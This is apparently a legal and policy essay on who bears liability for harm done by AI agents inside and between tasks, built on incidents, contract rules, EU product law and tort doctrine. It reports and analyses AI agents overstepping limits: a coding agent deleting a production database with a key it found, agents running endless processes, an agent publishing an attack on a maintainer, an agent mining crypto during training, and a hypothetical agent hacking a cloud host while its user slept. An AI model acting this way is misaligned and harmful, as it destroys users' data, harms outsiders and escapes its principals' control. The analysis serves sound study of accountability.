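The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent the command. The volume held the live database, so the command deleted that along with the backups that PocketOS could see.

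PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that he had no idea it could also delete data, and that Railway had given no warning. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys were available but conceded that the process had not made clear which one to choose. Abdelwahab also acknowledged that a deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while a deletion through its API, which programs use, took effect immediately.

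The date of the deletion comes from Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message about the recovery. Most of the other times come from Crane's post.

| Time | What happened | Who could prevent or undo the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | PocketOS creates the key and leaves it in a file | PocketOS, with a narrower key; Railway, with a delay on API deletions |
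| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume in nine seconds | Cursor or PocketOS, by requiring approval before the command |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive | Railway |
| Saturday morning | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them | Railway; PocketOS can only rebuild bookings from payment and email records |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data | Railway |
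| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data | No longer needed |

The three companies became responsible at different times. PocketOS took a risk when it left a powerful key where an agent could find it, although Crane has a reasonable excuse if Railway's process didn't show what the key could do. Cursor's agent made the choice that destroyed the data, so if Cursor is responsible for the loss, its responsibility began when the agent sent the command on Friday.

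Railway's responsibility began earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), described deleting the wrong volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window did not apply and quoted Railway's documentation, which said such deletions were permanent. Railway therefore knew that its API lacked the delay its dashboard had as a safeguard. It added the delay to the API after Crane's post.

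Friday's task was to work on the staging environment. The key existed before that task, and the rental companies' trouble came the next morning. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. The setup is therefore hard to ignore when assigning responsibility for the loss, even though the deletion happened during a task.

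### Three rules for the same loss

Whoever assigns responsibility for a side effect has to decide which moment determines who bears the loss. The obvious choices are when the agent acted and when the harm arose. A third option is to disregard the task and assign the loss to whoever could still have undone the effect.

Crane did not publish a total for the losses. Suppose they came to $30,000, of which $3,000 arose by Friday evening and $27,000 over the weekend. Suppose also that the staging task ended on Friday evening, that Railway could have restored the data by then, and that Cursor had promised to reimburse PocketOS for anything that fell within a task.

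| Rule | Cursor pays | Railway pays | PocketOS bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the act | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Time of the harm | $3,000 | $0 | $27,000 |
| Who could still have undone it | $0 | $27,000 | $3,000 |

A rule that dates a side effect by the act that caused it is the easiest to apply. Railway's system received the deletion command at a definite moment, and everything that followed from it gets the same date. But the parties may disagree about which act counts. Cursor could argue that it owed nothing because PocketOS created the key before there was any task. The contract should therefore specify that the act that counts is the agent's own. In the hotel case, the agent set the repeating timer on Thursday, so the flood would fall within the task.

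A rule based on the time of the harm produces arbitrary results. The agent would have done the same thing if the staging task had run until Monday, but Cursor would then have owed ten times as much. A provider could also reduce what it owed by ending its tasks sooner. The rule does give the provider a date after which it owes nothing more, and insurers use similar tests to decide which year's policy covers a late claim. But harm often has no single date. PocketOS lost its data on Friday, its customers lost bookings on Saturday, and Crane expected the billing records to take weeks to correct.

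The undo rule has the best effect on behaviour after an accident. Only Railway could restore the data, and under this rule each hour of delay would have cost it money. Railway's restoration also resembled the remedy Mance wanted in *Quoine*, because the deletion was plainly a mistake and the company reversed it without taking anything from anyone else.

Used alone, though, this rule has serious problems. A hosting company that kept no backups would owe nothing, because it could never undo anything, while one that did keep them would have to pay for being slow. Cursor would have owed nothing for a deletion that its own agent chose to make. And someone who can undo an effect may not know it exists. The hotel's manager could have cancelled the timer at any point on Friday, but the agent had not mentioned it in its report.

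Customers may not know what can be undone either. A Railway employee told the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April that the loss was permanent, but the company later recovered PocketOS's data from a snapshot. A children's science business that had accidentally deleted data inside its database asked for the same help in a support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway replied that this was a very different case because its safeguards were for deletions of a whole volume. An agent could have caused either kind of loss with a single command.

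The act and undo rules work better together. The time of the act would determine who reimburses PocketOS, so Cursor would pay it the full $30,000. Cursor could then recover $27,000 from Railway, because Railway knew about the deletion and could have restored the data by Friday evening. PocketOS would not have to prove which company was slow. But Cursor would need a contract with Railway, or a right under the general law, to recover that money. Otherwise, it would pay for Railway's delay. The contract should also treat a company as able to undo anything it had promised it could undo, so that hosting companies don't save money by having no backups.

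### How the EU's product liability law handles time

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and does not use the concept of a task. It applies to products that first go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive treats a developer of software, including AI systems, as a manufacturer. The company that built the model inside an agent can also be liable, as the maker of a component.

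Suppose the hotel with the rooftop pool is in Dublin, and the provider put its agent on the market on 1 February 2027. If a defect in the agent floods the flat below, the flat's owner can claim from the provider even if the agent had reported its task complete the night before. A contract between the hotel and the provider can't limit that claim, so a task boundary would affect only how the hotel and the provider divided the cost afterwards.

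Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive largely removes that defence while the manufacturer keeps control of the product. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a faulty update, or the failure to provide a security update, can make the manufacturer liable during that time. Suppose the agent's timers worked properly in February, but an update on 10 May made them repeat by default and the flat flooded on 14 May. The provider would be liable even though the defect did not exist when it sold the agent. It would normally not be liable if it had sent out a safety update and the hotel had failed to install it. But many agents run on the provider's own servers, and a provider that installs every update itself can't rely on a customer's failure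 to install one.

The injured person has three years to sue, counting from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. There is also a final cut-off, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives as 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years where an injury is slow to emerge. In the Dublin case, the 10 years would end on 1 February 2037. If the flat's owner discovered some damage in December 2036, she would have about two months to file her claim rather than three years.

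A substantial modification starts a new 10-year period for the modified product, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. A provider that regularly replaces the model inside its agent might never reach the end of that period. Such an update could also bring an agent released before December 2026 under the new rules. Parties are likely to dispute how large a change must be to qualify, because a new model can greatly change an agent's behaviour while its name and buttons stay the same.

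The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* explains that the court also presumes a defect if the product broke safety requirements or failed during normal use. If the defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it caused the damage in this case too.

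A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The flat's owner could argue that opening the valve on a night when nobody had asked for water was an obvious malfunction. If the court agreed, she would not have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the timer or the May update.

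If several companies are liable for the same damage, the one that pays can recover money from the others under national law. This resembles combining the act and undo rules, except that the right to recover comes from legislation rather than a contract.

PocketOS could not have used the directive even if the new rules had already applied to Cursor's agent and the company had been European. Only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover damage to data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as a duplicate payment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

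The directive also takes effect through national laws, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes one, people there generally can't enforce the new rules against private companies.

Someone whose loss the directive doesn't cover has to rely on a contract or prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law, partly because of recent incidents involving AI agents. For now, a European company in PocketOS's position would depend mainly on its contracts with the agent's provider and the hosting company.

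## Assigning what a continuously running agent does between tasks

Nobody had given the agent any work on the Friday the hotel's valve opened, but the timer came from Thursday's job. Some agents, though, keep running after a job ends and wake up on a schedule to look for more to do. What such an agent does at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may not belong to any defined task. The later-of rule keeps a task open until its last process stops, so it doesn't help assign actions that were never part of a task.

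### How an agent comes to act without a new instruction

A language model does nothing until software sends it a prompt. When an agent seems to act by itself, its software has sent a prompt that no person typed. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers or rented servers, can send such prompts in several ways.

The simplest trigger is a timer. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default (up to 48 times a day), or every hour with some kinds of login. The standard prompt is narrow, telling the model to follow a short checklist if there is one and to answer NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw's *Automation* explains that owners can also schedule jobs with their own instructions, such as a report at nine every morning.

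A standing order gives an agent what OpenClaw's *Standing orders* calls "permanent operating authority" for a programme of work. The owner writes down what the agent may do when it wakes, what triggers it, what needs a person's approval, and when the agent should stop and ask. In one sample order, the agent restarts a failed service without asking and contacts the owner only if the restart fails twice.

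In OpenClaw, a goal is an objective attached to a session. An agent normally stops when the model gives its final answer. OpenClaw's *Goal* explains that if a goal is still active then, the software sends the model a hidden message to continue. This repeats until the model marks the goal as complete or blocked, the owner stops it, a budget runs out or a run fails. The goal remains after the software restarts.

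Stored memory affects what the agent does once it is active, though it doesn't start any activity itself. OpenClaw keeps notes in files that the agent can edit, including some that contain the agent's operating instructions. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits that three agents made to their text files in 22 days.

An agent can also pass work on by starting a sub-agent, which is a separate session that works in the background, or an ordinary program that runs without any model. When a background program finishes, OpenClaw normally wakes the agent to deal with the result. An owner who sets the timer's interval to zero turns off the regular wake-ups but not these.

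Suppose a homeowner tells an agent on Monday to "keep the roof repair moving". The agent saves a note and creates a daily job. On Tuesday the job prompts the agent, which finds a roofer's quote for £9,000 in the inbox and starts a program to collect other prices overnight. The program finishes at 3 a.m. on Wednesday and prompts the agent again, and the agent accepts the £9,000 quote. The homeowner sent only the first of the three prompts.

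Coding agents have similar features. Anthropic's Claude Code has a goal command and a loop command. While background work delays a goal, Claude Code can check in up to three times without hearing from the user. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Hermes Agent allows one heartbeat per conversation and any number of scheduled jobs.

### Short requests that became permanent processes

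In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, tried four times to get them stuck in a loop.

A researcher first asked Ash, an agent, to watch some files until they stopped changing. Ash stopped after about three minutes, as a person would have. The researcher then asked Ash to keep writing the time to a file and to check that the file was up to date. Ash started two scripts that had no stopping condition, announced "Setup Complete!" and moved on. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but left both scripts running and offered to build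 a bigger version.

A conversation between Ash and a second agent, Flux, ended on its own after six minutes. But when the researcher told the two agents to answer each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days. They designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for Ash's messages. The exchange cost little because it used only about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words. A similar process that ordered goods or sent emails could have been expensive.

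The study is weaker evidence that agents look for work of their own. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely used the wake-ups to pursue a goal, and asked for detailed instructions even after an owner told them to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may explain some of this, although the researchers saw no change after an upgrade. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may need less prompting.

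An earlier incident in the same laboratory shows how easily someone can mistake a prompted act for an unprompted one. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to it. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly an AI's work, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his past contributions and accused him of hypocrisy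 and selfishness. The agent was still active on the software-sharing site GitHub afterwards, when nobody had yet claimed responsibility.

The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw with its own virtual machine and accounts, and that the owner called it a "social experiment". The owner apologised to Shambaugh and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before the agent published it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, adds that the owner had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on GitHub and write a blog.

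Whether the post was part of a task depends on how the task is defined. If the task was the proposed improvement, it ended when Shambaugh closed the proposal, before the post. If the task was to contribute to open-source software, it was still going on. The owner had defined no end for either, so both readings are reasonable. If a supplier had promised to cover acts "during a task", the two sides could have had a long dispute over whether that included the post.

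### When there is no customer

An agent called ROME diverted some computing power to mining cryptocurrency while researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training it, as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported. The researchers' paper, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, states that the task prompts did not request the mining and the tasks did not require it.

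The researchers first took the security alerts for an ordinary intrusion or a misconfigured firewall. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, they then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent, ROME, was using tools and running code. ROME was therefore performing training tasks at the time, so a rule based only on timing would have counted its conduct as part of them.

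Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that in 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. None of this was work for a customer. The developer had built the agent, chosen the test and was running the agent, so nobody else could answer for what it did. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing its agents' behavior as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Even if that is true, people at the company chose to run the test and decided how to contain it.

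If such an agent attacks a company, a task boundary can't limit the company's claim, just as it couldn't limit the flat owner's. The boundary could still affect the developer's insurance, because a policy that covers "services performed for customers" might not cover a test. The developer would then have to pay the claim itself.

### Three losses between tasks

Suppose the hotel keeps its agent running. It then faces three losses from acts that took place when no member of staff had a job open:

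- The timer from Thursday floods the flat, which costs £12,000.
- A standing order tells the agent to restart any pump that stops. It restarts one that a plumber had switched off for a repair, and water does £8,000 of damage to the shop next door.
- The agent wakes up, finds a bad review of the hotel and publishes false accusations about the reviewer, a caterer, who loses £20,000 of business. No instruction mentioned reviews.

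The table applies four possible rules for the time between tasks. For all four, we assume that each victim has a good claim against the hotel and that the provider has promised to reimburse the hotel in full for acts during a task. The lower tier is £5,000 per incident. For the ban, we also assume the provider promised that its software would block any act outside a task.

| Rule | Timer, £12,000 | Pump, £8,000 | Accusations, £20,000 |
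|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer answers at all times | Hotel £12,000 | Hotel £8,000 | Hotel £20,000 |
| A lower tier applies between tasks | Provider £5,000, hotel £7,000 | Provider £5,000, hotel £3,000 | Provider £5,000, hotel £15,000 |
| The agent may not act outside a task | Provider £12,000 | Provider £8,000 | Provider £20,000 |
| Each act goes back to the instruction behind it | Provider £12,000 | Provider £8,000 | No instruction to find |

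### The deployer answers at all times

This rule is best for victims because someone like the caterer doesn't have to find out whether the agent had just become active or was halfway through a job. It also places the loss on the party that chose to leave the agent running, gave it access and benefits from its work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares OpenClaw to a trustee, whose duty continues whether or not anyone has given an instruction. The comparison fits the deployer better than the software, because a court can order a deployer, like a trustee, to pay.

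California has already blocked one way to avoid this rule. Yao explains that under the state's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't use its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A hotel in California therefore couldn't answer the caterer just by saying the agent acted on its own. The law doesn't settle how the hotel and the provider should split the loss.

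A deployer could reasonably object that it would be paying for things it can't see or prevent. The hotel may not know that its agent activates every half-hour, because the provider set that schedule by default. A provider that bears none of the cost also has less reason to make its agents safer when idle. IMDA's working group expected that, without intervention, customers with little bargaining power might accept most of the risk.

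One reply is that the rule only has to determine who pays the victim. The hotel can pay the caterer and then recover some or all of the money from the provider under their contract. That answers most of the objection, but the hotel and the provider still need another rule to decide how much the hotel recovers.

The rule fails when nobody can find the deployer or the deployer has no money. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer in Shambaugh's case as unknown. Making that person liable at all times would have done little for Shambaugh, who didn't know whom to bring a claim against.

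### A lower tier between tasks

A provider could promise to cover harm the agent causes between tasks up to a lower limit than during tasks, as California's insurance rules do for ride-hailing drivers waiting for a request. The provider may refuse to give an open-ended guarantee for an agent that never switches off, but accept a fixed limit that it can price. Most wake-ups are also uneventful, since the agent checks a list and goes back to waiting.

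But an idle agent usually has the same tools and keys as a busy one, so when something goes wrong, the damage can be just as large. The caterer lost £20,000 whether or not the agent was on a job. Nobody has good data for setting the limit, either. Claims Journal reports that insurers have relatively little claims history for AI-caused losses, which makes the risk hard to price.

California's legislators also had to guess at a limit, and injured pedestrians were still better off than under the old coverage gap. A provider and a deployer could start with a guess and raise the limit later.

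The more serious weakness is that a provider can move work into the period with the lower limit. By default, a regular OpenClaw wake-up times out after ten minutes at most, but a turn that resumes work after a background program finishes can run for up to 48 hours. If a contract counted both as time between tasks, two days of continuous work could fall under the lower limit. Companies did something similar in the New York lockouts, when they changed a status recorded by their own software to reduce what they had to pay.

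The parties could agree that a wake-up becomes a task as soon as the agent changes anything outside its own files. That would prevent the abuse but leave very little in the lower tier, mainly leaks and overloads that happen while the agent is reading.

### A ban on acting outside a task

If the agent may not act between tasks, there should be no losses to divide. OpenClaw has moved some way towards this. Its default wake-up prompt tells the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from past chats. In version 2026.8.1, the project removed an opt-in feature that inferred follow-ups from ordinary conversations and delivered them at a later wake-up. It now tells owners to create an explicit scheduled job instead.

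People run an agent all night so that it can act all night, and a ban on acting between tasks can allow for this if the parties define the expected jobs as tasks. A hotel whose pump fails at 3 a.m. wants the agent to respond immediately rather than leave a message for the morning. The parties can define a pump task that starts when a pump stops and ends when the pump is running again or the agent calls an engineer. The ban would then apply only to things that nobody had thought to list, and the agent could still read its sensors and send alerts.

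A ban needs a way to enforce it, and an instruction in a prompt does very little. During the *Agents of Chaos* study, the agent Ash said more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but replied again whenever someone new wrote to it. It had no way to mute the channel. Even blocking the model wouldn't have stopped the pool timer, which ran without it.

The ban also doesn't settle who pays when the agent breaks it. If the provider had promised to block such acts, it would have to pay for all three losses. But if the ban were only an instruction from the hotel, the provider could treat the breach as the hotel's responsibility. The hotel's insurer might also argue that the policy covers only permitted uses, which could leave the hotel without coverage, much like a waiting driver whose policy had a broad livery exclusion.

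A ban therefore works best as a technical limit on a few dangerous tools. The hotel could have set the agent's power to publish, pay or delete to expire at the end of each task. That would have protected the caterer and still let the agent restart the pump.

### Tracing each act to an instruction

Tracing suits these systems because every prompt has a source. OpenClaw records in the session transcript whether the regular timer, a scheduled job or a finished program started a turn. At the hotel, the flood traces back to Thursday's instruction and the pump to the standing order. If each use of a standing order counts as a task, the provider's promise covers both losses.

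The rule also encourages people to write narrower orders. OpenClaw's sample order for social media requires the owner to review every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. If the agent that attacked Shambaugh had worked under that order, its owner would have had to review the post only if the agent wrote it in the first 30 days.

But a broad enough order would cover almost anything. If the hotel had told its agent to "look after our reputation", the false accusations would probably trace back to that instruction, even though no manager wanted them. The owner in Shambaugh's case could likewise complain that they allowed the agent to blog but didn't want what it posted.

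Tracing identifies only the instruction behind an act, so the parties can still dispute whether the agent exceeded that instruction's scope. If the instruction was vague, whoever worded it was in the best position to make it clearer.

Tracing an agent's action back to an instruction can lead to the wrong person. A researcher who owned neither Ash nor Flux started their nine-day conversation without the owner's agreement. The trace can also lead back to the agent, because an OpenClaw agent can edit the file that holds its instructions and may have written the one it is following. ROME's mining and the attack on the caterer can't be traced to any instruction. Even when there was an instruction, tracing an action to it requires a record of the link, and an earlier version of OpenClaw created no background task record for a regular wake-up.

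### Combining the rules

The hotel and the provider can combine these rules because they address different questions. The deployer should be responsible to outsiders at all times, because a victim can't be expected to investigate an agent's wake-ups. The two companies should use tracing to decide which of them bears the loss, along with a technical ban on the most dangerous tools.

A lower tier is a useful fallback for the remaining acts, which trace back to no instruction or only to one the agent wrote for itself. With the £5,000 limit, the provider would reimburse £12,000 for the timer, £8,000 for the pump and £5,000 for the accusations. The hotel would bear the other £15,000.

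A hotel with any bargaining power should ask for a higher liability limit for untraceable acts. The hotel could have done little to protect the caterer short of removing the agent's power to publish or switching it off, while the provider designed the software and chose the model. IMDA's group suggested considering whether the parties who benefit from an agent also carry a matching share of the risk. A provider that charges monthly for an always-on agent earns money from its idle hours too.

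### Where the comparison with drivers breaks

A ride-hailing driver is still a legal person when she is logged off (Period 0). If she hits a pedestrian then, the pedestrian can sue her, and her personal insurance policy applies. An AI agent can't be sued, own money or buy insurance. If the provider and the deployer both succeed in excluding the time between tasks from their responsibility, the agent has no insurer of its own, and the victim may get nothing. A boundary that ends one company's responsibility without assigning it to anyone else is therefore more dangerous to victims when it applies to an agent than to a driver.

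An agent also has no other job or personal life. Lyft won *Marez* because the driver was going home from another job and the trip did nothing for Lyft, and a deployer can't make that argument about an agent. ROME's mining comes closest to a personal errand, but ROME couldn't have owned the coins. An act between tasks may be useless to the deployer or contrary to its instructions, but there is no employee whose personal business it could have been.

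Time is also a poor measure of the risk. A driver waiting for a job is often moving through traffic and can hit someone at any moment, but an agent that has left nothing running can't harm anyone between wake-ups. An agent that wakes for a minute every half-hour is active for only 48 minutes a day, yet it could publish an attack or empty an account in any one of them. An insurer would learn more from the number of wake-ups and the tools available at each than from the hours the agent spent waiting.

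An agent can also be in more than one period at a time because, unlike a driver with one car, it can run several sub-agents at once. It may have finished the manager's job, be halfway through the accountant's and be waiting for a background program to finish for the chef. A single status for the whole agent would fit only one of these jobs. The parties need to classify each act separately, which is another reason to prefer tracing.

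Even switching off is more complicated for an agent than for a driver, who goes offline with a tap. To put an OpenClaw agent into something like Period 0, its owner would have to turn off the regular wake-ups, delete the scheduled jobs, clear any goal, stop every background program and cancel the keys. An owner who forgot one of these steps might believe the agent was off when it wasn't.

### Robotaxis

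A robotaxi is a closer parallel to an agent than a human driver is, because neither has a personal insurance policy. Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, enacted in 2012, required manufacturers to show $5 million in insurance, a bond or their own funds before testing autonomous vehicles on public roads. It set the same amount for companies that applied to put such vehicles into general use. The amount is no lower for a car waiting for a passenger, so a pedestrian hit by one doesn't need to know what the car was doing. This is close to the rule that the deployer is responsible at all times.

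It doesn't remove every boundary. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Happens to Auto Insurance When There Are No Drivers?*, Dan Bratshpis, who co-founded an insurance company for on-demand drivers, argues that it is unsettled what is insured once a person drives a Waymo robotaxi in for service. If a technician damages a radar unit and the car later crashes, the loss might fall under car insurance or product liability. Bratshpis's company has an interest in selling new kinds of cover, but the problem is real. An agent's provider creates a similar problem whenever its engineer changes a setting between jobs, as happened with the dental clinic's double-booking warning.

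The robotaxi rule also depends on the state knowing who the operator is. A company must show proof of insurance to get a permit, and it needs the permit before its cars can carry the public. But anyone with a rented server can start an OpenClaw agent and give it an email account and a blog without telling anyone.

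## Judging acts during a task that nobody asked for

Suppose the water pressure drops at 22:00 on Thursday, while the hotel's agent is refilling the pool. To fill the pool faster, the agent closes the supply to a launderette in the same building, which loses £900 of trade. At 22:30 it starts using a neighbouring firm's server to mine cryptocurrency, which costs that firm £3,000. The manager gave the instruction at 21:00 and the agent reported at 23:05, so both acts fall inside the task on any sensible choice of start and end events. Closing the supply was a bad way to fill the pool, but the mining had nothing to do with the pool. A provider that promised to cover "acts during a task" would have to pay for both.

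### Frolic and detour

Courts have long separated these two kinds of misconduct by employees. In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked down a pedestrian in London. A witness for the cart's owner said that it never went to that part of the city on business. The pedestrian's lawyer suggested that the owner's servants had gone out of their way to visit a friend. The judge, James Parke, told the jury that the owner would be liable if his servants had made a detour while on his business, but not if the driver was on "a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the pedestrian £30.

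The modern American version is section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits while doing assigned work or otherwise acting under the employer's control. It isn't liable for an act within an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a delivery driver hits someone while speeding to finish her round, her employer is liable, but not if she hits someone while taking the van to the seaside for the day.

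An employer can therefore be liable for something it never permitted. Parke's direction covered a driver who took a detour against his master's implied commands, as long as he was still on his master's business. The scope of employment is wider than the scope of authority, which includes only what the employer allowed.

If the hotel's agent were an employee, the hotel would probably have to pay the launderette, because the agent closed the valve to fill the pool. The mining looks like a frolic, so the firm next door would have to sue the employee.

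### Yao's framework

Yao applies the distinction to AI agents using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which people have plans that fit together, and each person relies on the other to do their part and adjusts to what the other does. Yao claims that people rely on AI agents as if the agents shared plans with them, without claiming that they do in Bratman's full sense. Yao adds that harm often follows when an agent's steps depart from what the person had in mind.

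The framework has three types of interaction, and joint planning comes in two forms.

| Interaction | Example | Legal rule | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step, as with a search engine | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps | "Book me a flight" | Independent-contractor test | The developer or deployer for risky methods; the user for methods they controlled or knowingly approved |
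| Joint planning: the AI advises and the person acts | Lawyers filed court cases that ChatGPT had invented, in *Mata v. Avianca* | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who didn't check, or the developer if the interface hid the uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot moves, unprompted, towards encouraging self-harm | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

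Under the independent-contractor test, someone who specifies only the result and leaves the method to the person hired is generally not liable if that person's method is careless.

A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident, using the agent's records to answer four questions:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
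- Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk line without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or something that affected outsiders?

A step counts as joint planning if it connects to the goal, even if nobody authorised it. It is drift if it has no such connection or pursues a new final aim. If a step crosses a high-risk line, the agent should have asked first, but crossing the line doesn't turn joint planning into drift. By these tests, closing the launderette's supply was joint planning and the mining was drift.

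The sorting rule is a better guide than Yao's general description of drift, which is too broad. That description includes an agent that starts "unvetted tool calls" without confirming them. Agents constantly make tool calls that nobody has vetted, so it would cover the launderette case and much ordinary work.

Treating the agent as a contractor rather than an employee usually frees the user from liability for the agent's methods. Yao prefers the contractor model because a user who types one sentence doesn't choose whom the agent writes to or what terms it offers. But many users could stop the agent, take away its tools or demand approval at every step, and a right to control the method is normally enough to make someone an employer, even if they never use it. The contractor test also rewards vague instructions, because users who specify less have less control over the agent. Yao partly addresses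 this by increasing the user's share of the fault where the user knowingly gave the agent broad powers.

### The Davos sponsorship

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Yao recounts that the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman while Heyneman slept. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

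Sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into a conference, so Yao treats the deal as joint planning if the records show that the agent chose it for that purpose. Heyneman set the goal but did not approve the method, and a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable for letting an agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general power to make contracts, he might share the blame.

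Three companies could have added the spending cap, and the framework has no formula for dividing the loss among them. The instruction is also ambiguous, because someone who authorises broad outreach may be thinking only of meetings. The size of the loss is uncertain too, since Heyneman got to attend in return for the €4,000.

The contractor test also doesn't settle whether the organisers could have held Heyneman to the deal, because it governs liability for wrongs such as carelessness, and the sponsorship was an agreement. People are often bound by contracts that an independent contractor, such as a broker, makes for them. If Heyneman had let the agent write from his own email account, the organisers could have argued that he had made it look authorised, as the texting company could in the dental clinic's case. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats liability for voluntary reliance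 on an agent separately from the external liability of its developer and deployer. Heyneman chose to rely on his agent, but the people in the next two cases had no such choice.

### A class that opens at midnight

IMDA's working group tested negligence law on an invented case. Company Y supplies an AI personal assistant that operates a web browser. Y's terms forbid illegal uses and warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible. A customer, Alice, keeps her personal and card details in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z, and gives the agent a link to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

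Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in causes Z further downtime and exposes other customers' files, and thieves use the data to steal some of those customers' identities. In its written reasoning, the agent states that this was a high-impact action and that it would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

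Every company in the chain could foresee that its carelessness might hurt someone like Z. But Singapore law also requires proximity, a close enough relationship between the parties, for a duty of care to exist. This was the obstacle, because a duty to Z and its customers would be almost a duty to the whole world. Some members argued that control over the agent supported a duty. It is also harder for a company to claim it had no outsiders in mind when it intends its product for use at scale and people expect it to patch security holes.

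To assess breach, the group examined what each party could have done with what it controlled. The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, added guardrails against illegal acts and disclosed how reliably the model asks for confirmation. Y could have tested for the same failings and built better means of supervision. The company that supplied the browser tool had a good argument that it was not in breach, because the tool had correctly carried out the agent's clicks, though the company might have blocked a site known to be harmful. Z's own security would matter too, and the group asked whether online services should now take precautions against agents in particular.

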